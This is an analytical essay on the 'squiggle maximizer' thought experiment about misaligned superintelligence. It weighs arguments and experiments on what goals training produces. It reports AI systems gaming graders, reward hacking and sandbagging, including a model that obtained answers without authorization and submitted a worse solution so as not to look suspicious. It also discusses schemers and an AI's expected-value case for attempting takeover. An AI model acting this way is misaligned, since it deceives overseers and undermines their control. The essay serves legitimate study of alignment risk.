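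Checking and guarding also matter when the AI wants as many objects as possible, because they can cost about the same for a small object as for a large one. Suppose that each object takes, beyond its own mass, resources worth $c$ grams of material. The AI can then make $M/(m+c)$ objects. If $c$ is a tenth of a gram, going from one-gram objects to 1,000-atom ones raises the yield per gram of resources from about 0.9 to 10. That is an elevenfold gain rather than a gain of $5 \times 10^{19}$, and once the object weighs much less than $c$, there is almost nothing to gain by shrinking it further. If larger objects are also worth somewhat more, with $a$ between 0 and 1, the best mass is

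$$m = \frac{a}{1-a}\,c.$$

For $a = \tfrac{1}{2}$ that equals $c$, so the AI would make objects weighing a tenth of a gram, visible without a microscope. An AI that could lay down molecules in bulk, without handling each one individually, would have a very small $c$ and would again make squiggles. Nobody knows which case is more realistic.

### An agent that wants many things

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect an AI to have a single goal. In *Orthogonality*, which uses the example of an AI that makes microscopic titanium cubes, they say that the only preferences gradient descent makes disproportionately easy to instil are "complex, weird, and unintended ones". An AI with complex preferences could still make simple squiggles, because squiggles can be the product of one goal among many, and the other goals may do little to limit them.

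Some goals are satiable. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but most people with enough oxygen don't stockpile it. Other goals, such as making the world better, have no obvious end point. Yudkowsky and Soares note that adding a satiable goal to an insatiable one gives an insatiable set of goals. Suppose an AI had ten goals that it could fully satisfy using one star's resources each, and an eleventh goal of making as many squiggles as possible. In a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, it would use all but ten of them for squiggles.

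If an AI has several goals that can never be fully satisfied, how it divides its resources among them depends on how the value of each grows. Suppose it wants squiggles and 300-metre cheesecakes, and the value of each is proportional to the number made. It will put all its resources into whichever gives more value per gram. A cheesecake 300 metres tall and twice as wide weighs about $10^{14}$ grams, and the same mass of carbon would make $5 \times 10^{33}$ squiggles. Unless the AI values one cheesecake more than $5 \times 10^{33}$ squiggles, it will make no cheesecakes. Goals about things that can be made very small therefore have an advantage, although training could give an AI almost any exchange rate between its goals.

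If returns diminish, the AI splits its resources. Take the case where the value of each goal grows as the logarithm of the resources it gets:

$$U = \sum_k w_k \ln x_k,$$

where $x_k$ is the share of resources that goes to goal $k$ and $w_k$ is how much weight the AI gives it. The best plan gives each goal resources in proportion to its weight. A squiggle goal with one per cent of the weight gets one per cent of the galaxy, or a billion stars. By the same arithmetic, an AI that gave one per cent of the weight to human flourishing would leave people a billion stars too, which is far more than anyone has now.

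Much of the hope that a misaligned AI might spare people depends on something like this second case. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a preference for "free people getting what they want" that receives a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources. They doubt that it would turn out well, because the AI's other preferences would distort it, much as people who want to preserve nature might still want to edit out the parasites. The phrase also has many possible readings. The AI might hold humanity forever to the values of the 2020s, or decide that nearly all animals are people and build a paradise for nematodes. These warnings are fair, but Yudkowsky and Soares say themselves that they are possibilities rather than estimates. They don't establish how often a small amount of care would be the kind people would welcome.

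Complicated preferences can also lead to simple products more directly. If an AI judges each object by ten thousand subtle criteria, and its total score is the sum over all objects, some design gives the most points per gram, and the AI does best by making that design again and again. This is true however intricate the criteria are, because the repetition comes from adding up the scores. A preference about the whole collection, such as a taste for variety, would prevent it. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point about an AI that has every human value except the love of novelty, and therefore repeats the same "best" day forever.

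### How much depends on the size

Yudkowsky attaches little importance to the objects being small. He called small size a likelier-than-random guess that many things could make wrong, and said nothing else in his argument depends on it. He remarked that nickel squiggles the size of a solar system would be just as worthless.

Asked in the same discussion how likely it was that a misaligned superintelligence would primarily value small molecular squiggles, he put the odds at "maybe 1:3 against", and admitted that he hadn't considered the question before that day. He wrote that one in four uncontrolled superintelligences spending most of their resources on tiny squiggles didn't sound wrong by more than one or two orders of magnitude in either direction. That margin must apply to the odds, since a probability can't be ten times one in four. Two orders of magnitude either way gives a range from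 1:300, or about 0.3 per cent, to 100:3, or about 97 per cent. The estimate is best read as showing that he doesn't find squiggles absurd. It also covers only AIs that spend most of their resources this way, so an AI that controlled a galaxy and turned a tenth of it into squiggles would not count.

Ngo has a different argument for expecting such goals: more intelligent agents compress what they know and may simplify their goals in the process. Yudkowsky partly disagreed in his replies, writing that he wouldn't be shocked if an AI's goals ended up far more complicated than human ones. He suggested that gradient descent might create internal preferences much faster than evolution and a human lifetime of learning do. A significant fraction of those preferences might also survive the AI's reflection on itself, though he thought this much less likely. Alternatively, detailed random noise might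 get into the AI's first attempt at reflecting on its goals and then become permanent.

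## What do trained AI systems show so far?

No existing AI could turn a planet into molecular patterns, so nobody can test the whole argument. Experiments on existing models do bear on several of its steps, provided we distinguish the different things they measure. A *quirk of style* is a habit in what a model writes, such as overusing a word. A *preferred input* is something a model chooses or rates highly when researchers show it, such as a picture. A *final goal about matter* would lead a system to plan and act to increase the amount of some physical thing in the world, for its own sake and whether or not anyone rewarded it. A squiggle maximizer needs such a goal, and a model can have any number of quirks and preferred inputs without one. Researchers have documented quirks and preferred inputs in some detail, but no published study appears to have shown a final goal about matter.

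### Goblins

The argument starts from the claim that training reinforces whatever happens to go along with reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a clear case. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its uses of "goblin", which makes the word about 78 times as common per response with that setting as without it.

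OpenAI had been training this personality with a reward for playful, nerdy writing. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited, that reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them. Then the habit spread. As goblins became more common under the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions, where the reward had never applied. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own answers as training data helped the habit along. It removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, and employees soon noticed goblins in that model too. (Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics. Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

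So training can reward something by accident, and the resulting habit can spread beyond the conditions that produced it. But the reward did favour goblins, even though nobody knew, so the original mistake was closer to outer than to inner misalignment. Only the spread to other settings went beyond what OpenAI had rewarded. The model put goblins in its metaphors, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it would go out of its way to bring goblins about, for instance by steering people towards fantasy novels.

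### Objects in a maze

A set of small maze experiments comes closest to testing goals about objects. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does. An agent got one point for reaching the object and lost a tenth of a point for every other step. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each and 96 more on two objects in sequence. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, often ones it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first. The tests covered 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs for each.

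The training gave the agents no reason to have consistent preferences among unfamiliar objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave every object a score $s$ for each agent and modelled the chance that the agent picks $A$ over $B$ as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

If one object scores two points higher than another, an agent should pick it about 88 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, compared with about half for guessing.

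This supports the claim that a trained agent can competently pursue things its designers never rewarded, but gives less support to the idea that those things will be bizarre. The agents tended to pursue objects that shared a feature with the training object, and shape usually influenced their choices more than colour. Brown and Young could predict an agent's preferences quite well from its training history, using a model with few parameters. However, their world had only a handful of shapes and colours, which limited how strange the agents' preferences could be.

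The agents that trained on two objects are more worrying. They still valued features of the first object after training on the second, and when both objects shared a feature, the agents could learn to value a new feature less. An agent that learns to reach red crosses and then red rings ends up valuing rings less than it would if the crosses had been black. Developers also train chatbots in stages, so an accidental preference from an early stage might survive the later ones.

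Still, "preference" here means only which of two shapes on a screen an agent reaches more often. The agents couldn't make objects, and each run ended when the agent reached a shape, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent would want a second cross, let alone a vast number of them.

### Pleasing the grader

Much of the recent training of large language models uses automated graders, which might run a model's code and check whether it passes tests. A model could learn to do what its developers want or to do whatever the grader rewards. Both produce the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

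Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They wrote thousands of fake documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the grader prefers some feature $f$ while the developers prefer its opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy's work shows the feature, the measure of grader-pleasing is

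$$R(\text{grader likes } f) - R(\text{developers like } f).$$

The result is positive for a model that follows its grader and negative for one that follows its developers. Most tests used a log-odds version of this formula, which still registers changes when a rate is close to 0 or 100 per cent. As a check, the researchers applied the method to models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, though on three of four sets of tasks the user-pleasing model seemed to lean slightly towards the grader.

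They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its work only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40 per cent of the time if the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and 24 per cent of the time if they said the reverse. For a late version the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence also rose on average for harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, while the relative influence of users, leadership and European law changed much less.

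Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests through training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. One shifted an average of 86 points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The other shifted 15 points, compared with 2. Cheating of this kind, called reward hacking, doesn't require any concept of reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a game-playing AI that scored highly by spinning its boat in circles, with no idea of what was scoring it. Reward-seeking, by contrast, means working out what will be rewarded and acting accordingly. In one of the cases Højmark and colleagues cite, Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model got unauthorized access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if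 anyone checks".

The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a first attempt to reproduce it in another model, didn't find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after this kind of training. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model might mean only that the documents hadn't worked properly, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this one.

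There is still a theoretical reason to expect grader-pleasing. Suppose a training run has a million episodes, spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A trick that helps with only one kind has 100,000 chances to earn reward. With a thousand kinds of task, it has only 1,000, while the habit of working out what the grader will reward has a million in either case. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking becomes dominant if training is varied enough, even if it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

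A drift towards pleasing the grader supports the squiggle story's claim that training can miss its target. The late version of o3 could look well behaved for as long as it believed that the grader rewarded good behaviour, and its developers could not have seen the difference from its scores. But the drift is evidence against the claim that the resulting goal would be arbitrary. A grader is present in every episode, so it is one of the first things one would expect training to pick up on. By the same reasoning, a goal about kinked molecules is much less likely. A liking for them might help a system that only designs medicines, but it is useless to one that also writes code and answers legal questions.

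An AI that already wanted kinked molecules, and understood that it was in training, could seek high scores so that nobody would change its goal. Højmark and colleagues say that their test can't distinguish an AI like that from one that wants high scores for their own sake, so their results can't rule out a hidden goal about molecules. The results aren't evidence for one either, since an AI with almost any other long-term goal would have the same reason to seek high scores. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as just one of a family of motivations that training might favour, without giving it special status.

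### Stated preferences

The squiggle scenario also assumes an AI whose preferences are consistent enough to act like a utility function. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested something close to this by giving language models many choices between scenarios and checking whether the answers fitted a single consistent ranking. The answers of more capable models fitted better, which is decent evidence that training produces ordered preferences that nobody programmed in. It is much weaker evidence that those preferences are foreign to people, because a model that had absorbed one consistent human outlook from its training text would pass the same test. The models were also only answering questions, and a model can rank outcomes consistently without trying to bring any of them about.

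The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, is more revealing because it looked for what models like most. It measures how far models behave as though things are going well or badly for them, without assuming that they feel anything. Their everyday preferences are easy to understand. Creative work scored +1.32, tedious tasks −0.33, and users' attempts to get around the model's safeguards −1.63. The team then used optimization to search for inputs that models would choose over everything else.

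The winning texts described cosy scenes. The one for Qwen 2.5 72B, an open Chinese model, begins "Warm sunlight filtering through leaves, gentle breeze, sound of children's laughter nearby" and later mentions fresh bread and a cup of tea. In contrived comparisons, models chose such a text over saving a human life. The team made the images by adjusting pixels directly, and people see only noise in them. Models described them as showing kittens, baby pandas, smiley faces or, in one case, a smiling woman with a laughing baby. According to Fortune (2026), such an image also led a model to report greater wellbeing and made it less likely to end a conversation.

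The model treats an image in which no person can see a face as a smiling face, and prefers it to real pictures of nice things. This is uncomfortably close to the tiny smiling faces that Yudkowsky warned about. But the models may be mistaken about what they are looking at, like someone who waves at a waxwork thinking it is a person. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI can tell a molecular smiley from a human being and wants the smiley anyway. To test for that, researchers would have to explain to a model that the picture is noise, make sure that it understood, and see whether it still chose the picture.

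The Center for AI Safety also reports "addiction-like" behaviour, in which models repeatedly sought out their favourite inputs. This goes further than rating an input highly, but the models were still seeking something like an experience, and they were not trying to fill the world with anything. There is also a dispute about whether such measurements track a real internal state. In response to these doubts, *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes three tests that a claim about such a state should pass.

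### What a learned scorer likes most

For open-ended questions, developers often grade answers with a *reward model*, a neural network trained on human judgements to score each answer. A reward model has no goals, but it provides a simple way to see what happens when someone searches hard for whatever a learned standard rates highest.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, attacked the reward model that ranked first on a standard benchmark. They trained a second AI to find text that would score well, and let it search outside ordinary language. The two versions of the attack produced meaningless fragments in a mixture of languages, which averaged 33.64 and 43.78, compared with 17.48 for answers written by GPT-5. In the stronger version, all 800 pieces of gibberish scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same question. Random gibberish scored −3.42 and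 never outscored GPT-5, so the reward model was favouring very particular gibberish, which nobody had put in its training data on purpose, rather than gibberish in general.

This fits the claim that a learned standard can agree with people on ordinary examples and disagree with them completely on unusual ones. It doesn't show that the highest-scoring text is gibberish, because the attack deliberately scrambled the second AI's words, which steered the search away from readable text. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the penalty that developers often use to keep a model close to its starting point. Some scorers are also harder to exploit than others. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) optimized short strings to raise the scores given by networks that grade the steps of a mathematical solution. One network's score rose from 0.237 to 0.954, but a larger network's rose only from 0.287 to 0.352,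 and the score from a third, which counted only the worst step of a solution, fell.

Whether the highest-scoring result looks like noise depends heavily on the search method. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used several methods to try to recover a hidden instruction to love cats from data that a model had produced under that instruction. One method returned "You are a deeply passionate lover of cats", while another returned a string of fragments that included "fungal" and "Willow". Searches that stay within fluent language tend to produce clichés. In *Self-Rewarding Large Vision-Language Models for Optimizing Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), a model rewrote prompts for an image generator and judged the pictures itself, and its favourite additions were "fantasy" and "intricate". An AI that designs matter atom by atom would be about as unconstrained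 as the pixel searches, which is a reason to take their noise-like results seriously.

Chance can affect the result of training as much as the method does. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small model on the marks from 0 to 9 that it gave its own answers, without giving it any criteria. Sixty runs started from the same model and used the same questions in the same order. Some of the resulting models talked of bliss or love for the universe, one expressed loyalty to the Party, one produced hyphenated word salad, and one announced its own full marks. Zhong calls it a toy project, and most of the questions were about the model itself, but it is the best illustration so far of training that leads to an outcome nobody could have predicted.

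The gibberish also suggests how an ordinary motive could lead to something like squiggles. Suppose an AI wanted high scores from a learned grader for their own sake, and nobody could stop it any longer. It might do best by producing the same worthless string over and over. But it would want the string only for the score, and would lose interest if the grader stopped scoring it highly, whereas a squiggle maximizer wants its molecular pattern whether or not anything scores it.

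## What does the revised example concede to critics?

No experiment has produced an AI that wants to fill the world with some pattern, so the case for the squiggle maximizer rests mostly on argument. Critics aimed their standard objections at the older story, in which somebody orders the paperclips. In Yudkowsky's version nobody orders anything, so he can answer three of the objections largely by agreeing with them. But his version makes the fourth objection, about how likely the story is, harder to answer.

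### "Nobody would give a machine that goal"

A company whose AI could take the Earth apart would have better uses for it than making paperclips. Defenders of the older story reply that paperclips stand in for goals people might really choose. According to GreaterWrong, the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine, and because paperclips stir no strong feelings, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. An AI told to eliminate cancer could go wrong in the same way, by vaporizing every human being. But the people giving that instruction would presumably specify that patients must survive, and would correct it if early results looked odd, so how frightening the story is depends on how careless they are.

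In the squiggle version, the designers can be as careful as you like with their instructions. They asked for medicines and rewarded good ones. Yudkowsky gives up the lesson most people take from paperclips, that you should be careful what you ask for, but keeps the claim that a competent team with decent intentions could destroy everyone. He then has to explain where the goal came from, which requires a theory of what goals training produces. The paperclip version doesn't need one if somebody typed the goal in.

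(None of this makes the older story false. People give AI agents badly thought-out goals every day, and a powerful agent could still do great harm by pursuing one of them.)

### "A machine that clever would know what was meant"

Critics object that an AI able to build factories would surely realize that whoever asked for paperclips wanted only a few boxes of them. Hibbard made much the same complaint about the tiny smiling faces. The objection has some force against the older story. If an AI's goal is to do what its owner wants, it has to work out what the owner meant, and a cleverer AI will be better at that. The older story leads to catastrophe only if the AI cares about the literal instruction and not about the person who gave it.

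The squiggle maximizer has no instruction to misread. It knows that the company wanted medicines and would be horrified by the molecule factories. This knowledge helps it predict what the company will do but gives it no reason to stop, just as people can understand what a telephone salesman wants without buying anything. GreaterWrong concedes that this looks like "super-stupidity", but only by the standards of someone who values life, love and variety.

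This reply works if the AI already has its goal, but while the AI is still in training, what it understands could affect which goal it gets. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5 per cent, argued along these lines in a 2023 response to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. Evolution couldn't select against a desire for ice cream in our ancestors, because ice cream didn't exist, whereas developers can penalize a model for acting on preferences they dislike. A language model, unlike those ancestors, has also already been exposed to the values it is supposed to learn.

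Understanding the good goal wouldn't change what a finished squiggle maximizer pursues, but it might prevent one from forming during training. Yudkowsky's argument therefore requires either that a bad goal takes hold before the model understands the good one, or that training favours the bad goal when both are available. He may be right about one of these, but the distinction between knowing and caring doesn't establish either.

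### "A paperclip is a human thing"

What counts as a paperclip depends on human habits, so it would be strange for an alien mind to care about paperclips above everything else. *But What If We Actually Want to Maximize Paperclips?* (snerx, 2023) raised practical difficulties with the example. A commenter replied that such difficulties reflect only "the fuzziness of all language", that whatever is inside the AI "just is whatever it is", and that the AI will take the atoms of our bodies regardless. This reply should satisfy anyone mainly concerned with survival, but it leaves open what the AI would make.

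An ordinary paperclip is about 33 millimetres long and made from about 100 millimetres of wire a millimetre thick. The smallest possible paperclip would be about one four-millionth that size, with wire about as thick as one iron atom. It would be a chain of roughly 100 atoms bent into loops, about 8 nanometres from end to end. (Bare iron atoms wouldn't stay in that shape, so a practical version would probably use carbon.) A sheet of paper is about 0.1 millimetres thick, some 12,000 times the clip's length, so the clip couldn't grip one fibre of the paper, let alone two sheets.

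An AI whose goal was to make real paperclips would reject a molecular squiggle shaped like one. It would need paper and clips large enough to hold it. If its concept of a paperclip required that somebody use it, the AI would also need people. Those people might lead miserable lives, but an AI that has to keep people around poses a different problem from one that has no use for them.

An AI with a pattern goal counts an object if its atoms are in the right arrangement. If a factory and a freak accident produced two objects that matched atom for atom, this AI would have to score them equally, while an AI with an artifact goal might count only the one from the factory.

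By moving to a pattern goal, Yudkowsky concedes that it would be odd for an AI to want paperclips as such. His argument still works because the AI still wants as much matter as it can get. The change also removes a small distraction, since paperclips, unlike molecular squiggles, are slightly useful to people.

He does take on the burden of explaining why the AI's concept would be about physical structure. A system that works only on molecules might well form such a concept. A language model learns from human writing, in which paperclips come up far more often than any particular kink in a molecule, so one would expect its goals to use mostly human categories, at least at first. (Jessica Taylor has argued that paperclips would come to look unnatural to smarter minds, which might eventually push an AI's goals away from those categories.)

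A pattern goal can also be about objects of ordinary size. If the AI learned from a manufacturer's specification that a paperclip is a steel object of certain dimensions, it would make steel objects of those dimensions however advanced it became. The boundaries of a pattern can also be unclear. The AI's concept has to settle whether a mirror-image molecule counts, or one containing a heavier isotope of carbon. Something in the AI, rather than human custom, has to determine the answer.

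### "It could happen, but why would it?"

A story can show that something is possible without showing that it is likely. This was less of a problem for the paperclip example, because Bostrom first used it to argue only that a superintelligence needn't have human motives, and a possible case is enough to support that. The squiggle story includes a claim about what training does, so it needs some evidence that training tends to have that result.

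People usually argue from "possible" to "likely" with a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to AI, the argument is that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so a superintelligence will probably have a goal that is not.

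In a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill objected that most directions in which he could fire a gun would miss the target, but that we can infer little from this about his chances of hitting it when he aims. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the argument to one popular with creationists, who count the possible proteins, observe that hardly any of them work, and conclude that working ones couldn't have arisen by chance. They didn't arise by chance alone, because natural selection kept the ones that worked. The comparison is fair up to a point, but natural selection tested proteins directly for the property that needed explaining, which was whether they worked. Training tests an AI's behaviour rather than its goal, which is what needs explaining here.

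Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attacked a version of the counting argument that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had discussed. That version concerns *schemers*, AIs that pretend to share their developers' aims while pursuing their own. A schemer could have almost any goal, while an AI that isn't a schemer must have benign motives, so there are "more" possible schemers. Belrose and Pope object that parallel reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Yudkowsky's own example of sorting pictures into smiles and non-smiles illustrates the objection. Exactly half of the ways of sorting that fit the labels put any given unlabelled picture among the smiles, so a network that chose among them at random would be right about new pictures half the time. Real networks do far better, so they can't be choosing at random.

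One reply is that networks generalize well because researchers worked hard to find techniques for it. Someone who knew none of those techniques would have been right to expect failure, and nobody yet knows the techniques that would reliably prevent scheming. That is a reason to worry, though it doesn't establish how much.

Another reply, on LessWrong, changes MacAskill's gun analogy by putting the target somewhere past the Moon and giving the shooter a musket. One can then predict a miss without knowing where the shot will land. The reasoning is that developers would have to either write down human values in full, which philosophers have tried and failed to do for millennia, or aim the AI precisely at working out those values for itself, which no known training target would do. This is a better argument than counting possible bad goals, because it is about how hard the good goal is to reach.

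Pope disputes that training would leave an AI's values far from human ones. He thinks that values form through fairly simple learning from complex data, and that a system trained on human data will end up with values relatively close to ours. Yudkowsky had said in an interview that it would be hard to get an AI to do even something as simple as duplicating a strawberry. Pope replied that single-minded goals are unusual, because the data contain far more examples of people balancing many goals than of people pursuing only one. If he is right, a pure squiggle maximizer is one of the harder things to produce by training. His point doesn't rule out the outcome, though, because an AI with many goals could still use most of a galaxy to make squiggles if that were the only goal it could never satisfy.

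### Which goals survive the training data?

Giving each goal a weight, instead of counting them all equally, makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that training favours simple goals, and that the weight of a goal $g$ halves with every extra bit needed to describe it:

$$w(g) = 2^{-K(g)},$$

where $K(g)$ is the length of the shortest description in bits. The weights of all goals then add up to at most 1, provided that no description is also the beginning of a longer one. Let the intended goal take 8,000 bits. (That is 1,000 bytes, the length Yudkowsky once imagined for an exact specification of worthwhile happiness.) Each accurate yes-or-no label rules out about half of the goals that have nothing to do with the intended one. After $n$ labels, the unrelated goals that still fit by luck have a total weight of about $2^{-n}$ at most. Compared with the weight of the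 intended goal, that is

$$\frac{2^{-n}}{2^{-8000}} = 2^{8000-n}.$$

After 8,100 labels the ratio is $2^{-100}$, or less than one in $10^{30}$, so it makes no difference that the bad goals still outnumber the good one by as much as before.

Some bad goals survive training because their overlap with the intended goal is systematic, not accidental. A million more mazes with red doors won't distinguish an agent that seeks doors from one that seeks red things. A few blue doors will, so separating the two goals depends on whether the developers think to include them.

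A schemer's goal survives for another reason. The schemer gives answers that score well whatever it wants, so no label counts against its goal. If the strategy of playing along takes $c$ bits to describe, then schemers with every possible goal have a total weight of up to $2^{-c}$, and they could outweigh the intended goal whenever $c$ is less than 8,000. So the counting argument still has some force for schemers, though not for anything else. However, gradient descent doesn't literally pick goals by this rule, and it may penalize the extra reasoning that scheming takes.

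Both sides of a long exchange on LessWrong agreed that real networks tend to learn simple functions, but they disagreed about how much this matters. The critic, who thought it quite probable that AI would kill everyone, objected to a popular explanation of the danger because it treated every AI that passes a test as equally likely. The critic said the explanation needed to address whether the *simplest* function that fits the data is a bad one. A defender replied that a function could be simple in the network's terms and still look weird and complicated to people. Nobody knows how to choose data that would specify a concern for human flourishing, so the defender thought anyone who builds such a system should have to show that it has that concern.

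The exchange didn't settle the question, partly because simplicity depends on what the network already knows. For a model that has read much of what people have written, "do what a considerate person would do" may take far fewer than 8,000 bits, since the model already has the concept. "Do whatever gets a high mark" may be shorter still, and the experiments with o3 suggest that it is a serious alternative. That goal could be disastrous in a powerful AI, but it isn't about molecules.

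The critic also argued that we can be fairly relaxed about current language models because they imitate text from the internet, which people can read. That reason no longer applies when AIs train other AIs on data they write too fast for anyone to check. But the danger then is that developers reward the wrong thing without noticing and get exactly what they rewarded, which is closer to the goblins than to squiggles.

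### The reply to MacAskill

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects more broadly that the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is an extended metaphor, built on an analogy with evolution, and contains no theory that data could refute. Bensinger (2025), in *A Reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, restated the case without evolution. He argued that training for success tends to produce minds full of internal drives whose combined effect happens to be good performance. Current models, he wrote, already show signs of such drives, some of them very strange, although companies try hard to make the models normal. He added that companies' fixes seem to hide problems without removing their causes, so a model that behaves well in English may misbehave when a user switches to Portuguese.

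This argument meets part of the complaint, because it could turn out to be wrong. If fixes began to carry over reliably to new languages and situations, its last step would fail. But it only supports the expectation that a powerful AI would have a messy set of goals. Concluding that the AI would fill a galaxy with squiggles takes further assumptions about how it would resolve that mess and what it would then find takes the fewest resources to make.

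MacAskill replied that nothing in Bensinger's response showed that an AI takeover was overwhelmingly likely. He still considers the danger serious, and puts the existential risk from AI at between 1 and 10 per cent, depending on the definition. He and Bensinger disagree mainly about how confident anyone can be that training will go badly wrong, and less about whether it could.

They also disagree about whether a bad goal would be fatal. MacAskill had suggested that people might live safely alongside even a superintelligent paperclip maximizer if it disliked risk and kept its promises. The standard definition excludes a dislike of risk about paperclips, because it makes value proportional to their number. Suppose the AI can have 1 per cent of all resources by agreement, or can attempt a takeover that has a 5 per cent chance of getting it everything. If value is proportional to resources, the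 takeover is worth 0.05 and the agreement 0.01, so it attempts the takeover. If value grows with the square root of resources, the agreement is worth

$$\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1,$$

while the takeover is still worth only 0.05, and the AI keeps the peace.

Bensinger answers that a dislike of risk protects people only while a takeover is risky. In the example, the cautious AI changes its mind once its chance of success passes 10 per cent. Leaving humans in charge is also risky for the AI, since they might build a second AI that is less cautious. He also thinks it very unlikely that an AI would value keeping promises for its own sake. The arithmetic supports his view if the AI keeps getting more capable and the offer stays the same, but it supports MacAskill's as long as people can improve the offer or keep the odds of a takeover low.

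### Would the result be worthless?

Yudkowsky cares much less about whether squiggles are small than about whether they are worthless, and he doesn't mean worthless only by narrow human standards. LessWrong's *Cosmopolitan value*, which he last edited in January 2017, accepts that people have often found strangers' ways repugnant or confusing and later learned to value them, and that we should therefore expect to find value in minds very unlike ours. It welcomes the prospect of an intergalactic civilization of non-organic beings who enjoy their lives in ways we wouldn't understand. But it predicts that a paperclip maximizer wouldn't build such a civilization, and that anybody who understood what the maximizer had built would be horrified. On this view, people who would let the AI go its own way have made a wrong prediction, but may share Yudkowsky's values.

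Arun disagrees in *Let's make paperclips!*, suspecting that a world devoted to paperclips would be "surprisingly rich", with counterparts to friendship and wonder. Filling a universe with anything is hard, and might keep many minds busy with science and mathematics. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that some of the mathematics might never run out.

Another commenter countered that when a strong Go player crushes a weak one, the final board is dull, just stones with a few holes. A squiggle maximizer would have interesting problems to solve while working out the best design and how to spread, and after that it would mostly make copies. If the interesting period lasted a million years and the squiggles a trillion, the interesting part would take up a millionth of the time, but it could still contain more thought and experience than all of human history. *Cosmopolitan value* claims that such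 agents wouldn't achieve even a tiny fraction of the *achievable* value. That could be true even if the future contained a great deal of value by our standards.

The AI's own satisfaction might also have value. If the AI were conscious and enjoyed its work, a hedonist would have to count that pleasure. But the pleasure would be in the AI, not in the squiggles, and the AI's goal gives it no reason to have more pleasure than the work requires. Matter used to build a larger mind can't become squiggles, so the AI would enlarge its mind only if that led to more squiggles overall.

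Some philosophers hold that it is good in itself for any agent to get what it wants, and on their view a galaxy of squiggles might be a great success. In *Being Nicer than Clippy* ("Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximizer), Carlsmith rejects the pure form of this view, partly because of what it implies about paperclip maximizers and sadists. He still thinks other agents' preferences deserve some weight, and he is unusually open to including agents that aren't sentient. So he would give an AI's wish for paperclips some weight, but far too little to justify handing over the galaxies.

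Carlsmith also distinguishes an AI that kills everyone from an AI that uses the galaxies badly, two things people tend to lump together. His example is a group of law-abiding people whose only peculiarity is spending their money on paperclips. They work hard, get rich honestly, and eventually own most of the reachable universe, while everyone else lives comfortably on estates that are enormous by today's standards. Carlsmith thinks turning nearly everything into paperclips would still be a catastrophic waste. But nobody has been murdered or robbed, and he thinks competing with such people for territory is very different from defending oneself against a killer.

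The converse case is just as awkward for Yudkowsky. A sufficiently powerful utilitarian might take people apart to make *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. The result would be wonderful by the utilitarian's standards, but everyone would still be dead. So the worthlessness of the squiggles can't be the only thing wrong with the squiggle story. It explains why losing the galaxies would matter, but the killing is wrong for reasons unrelated to what the killer makes afterwards.

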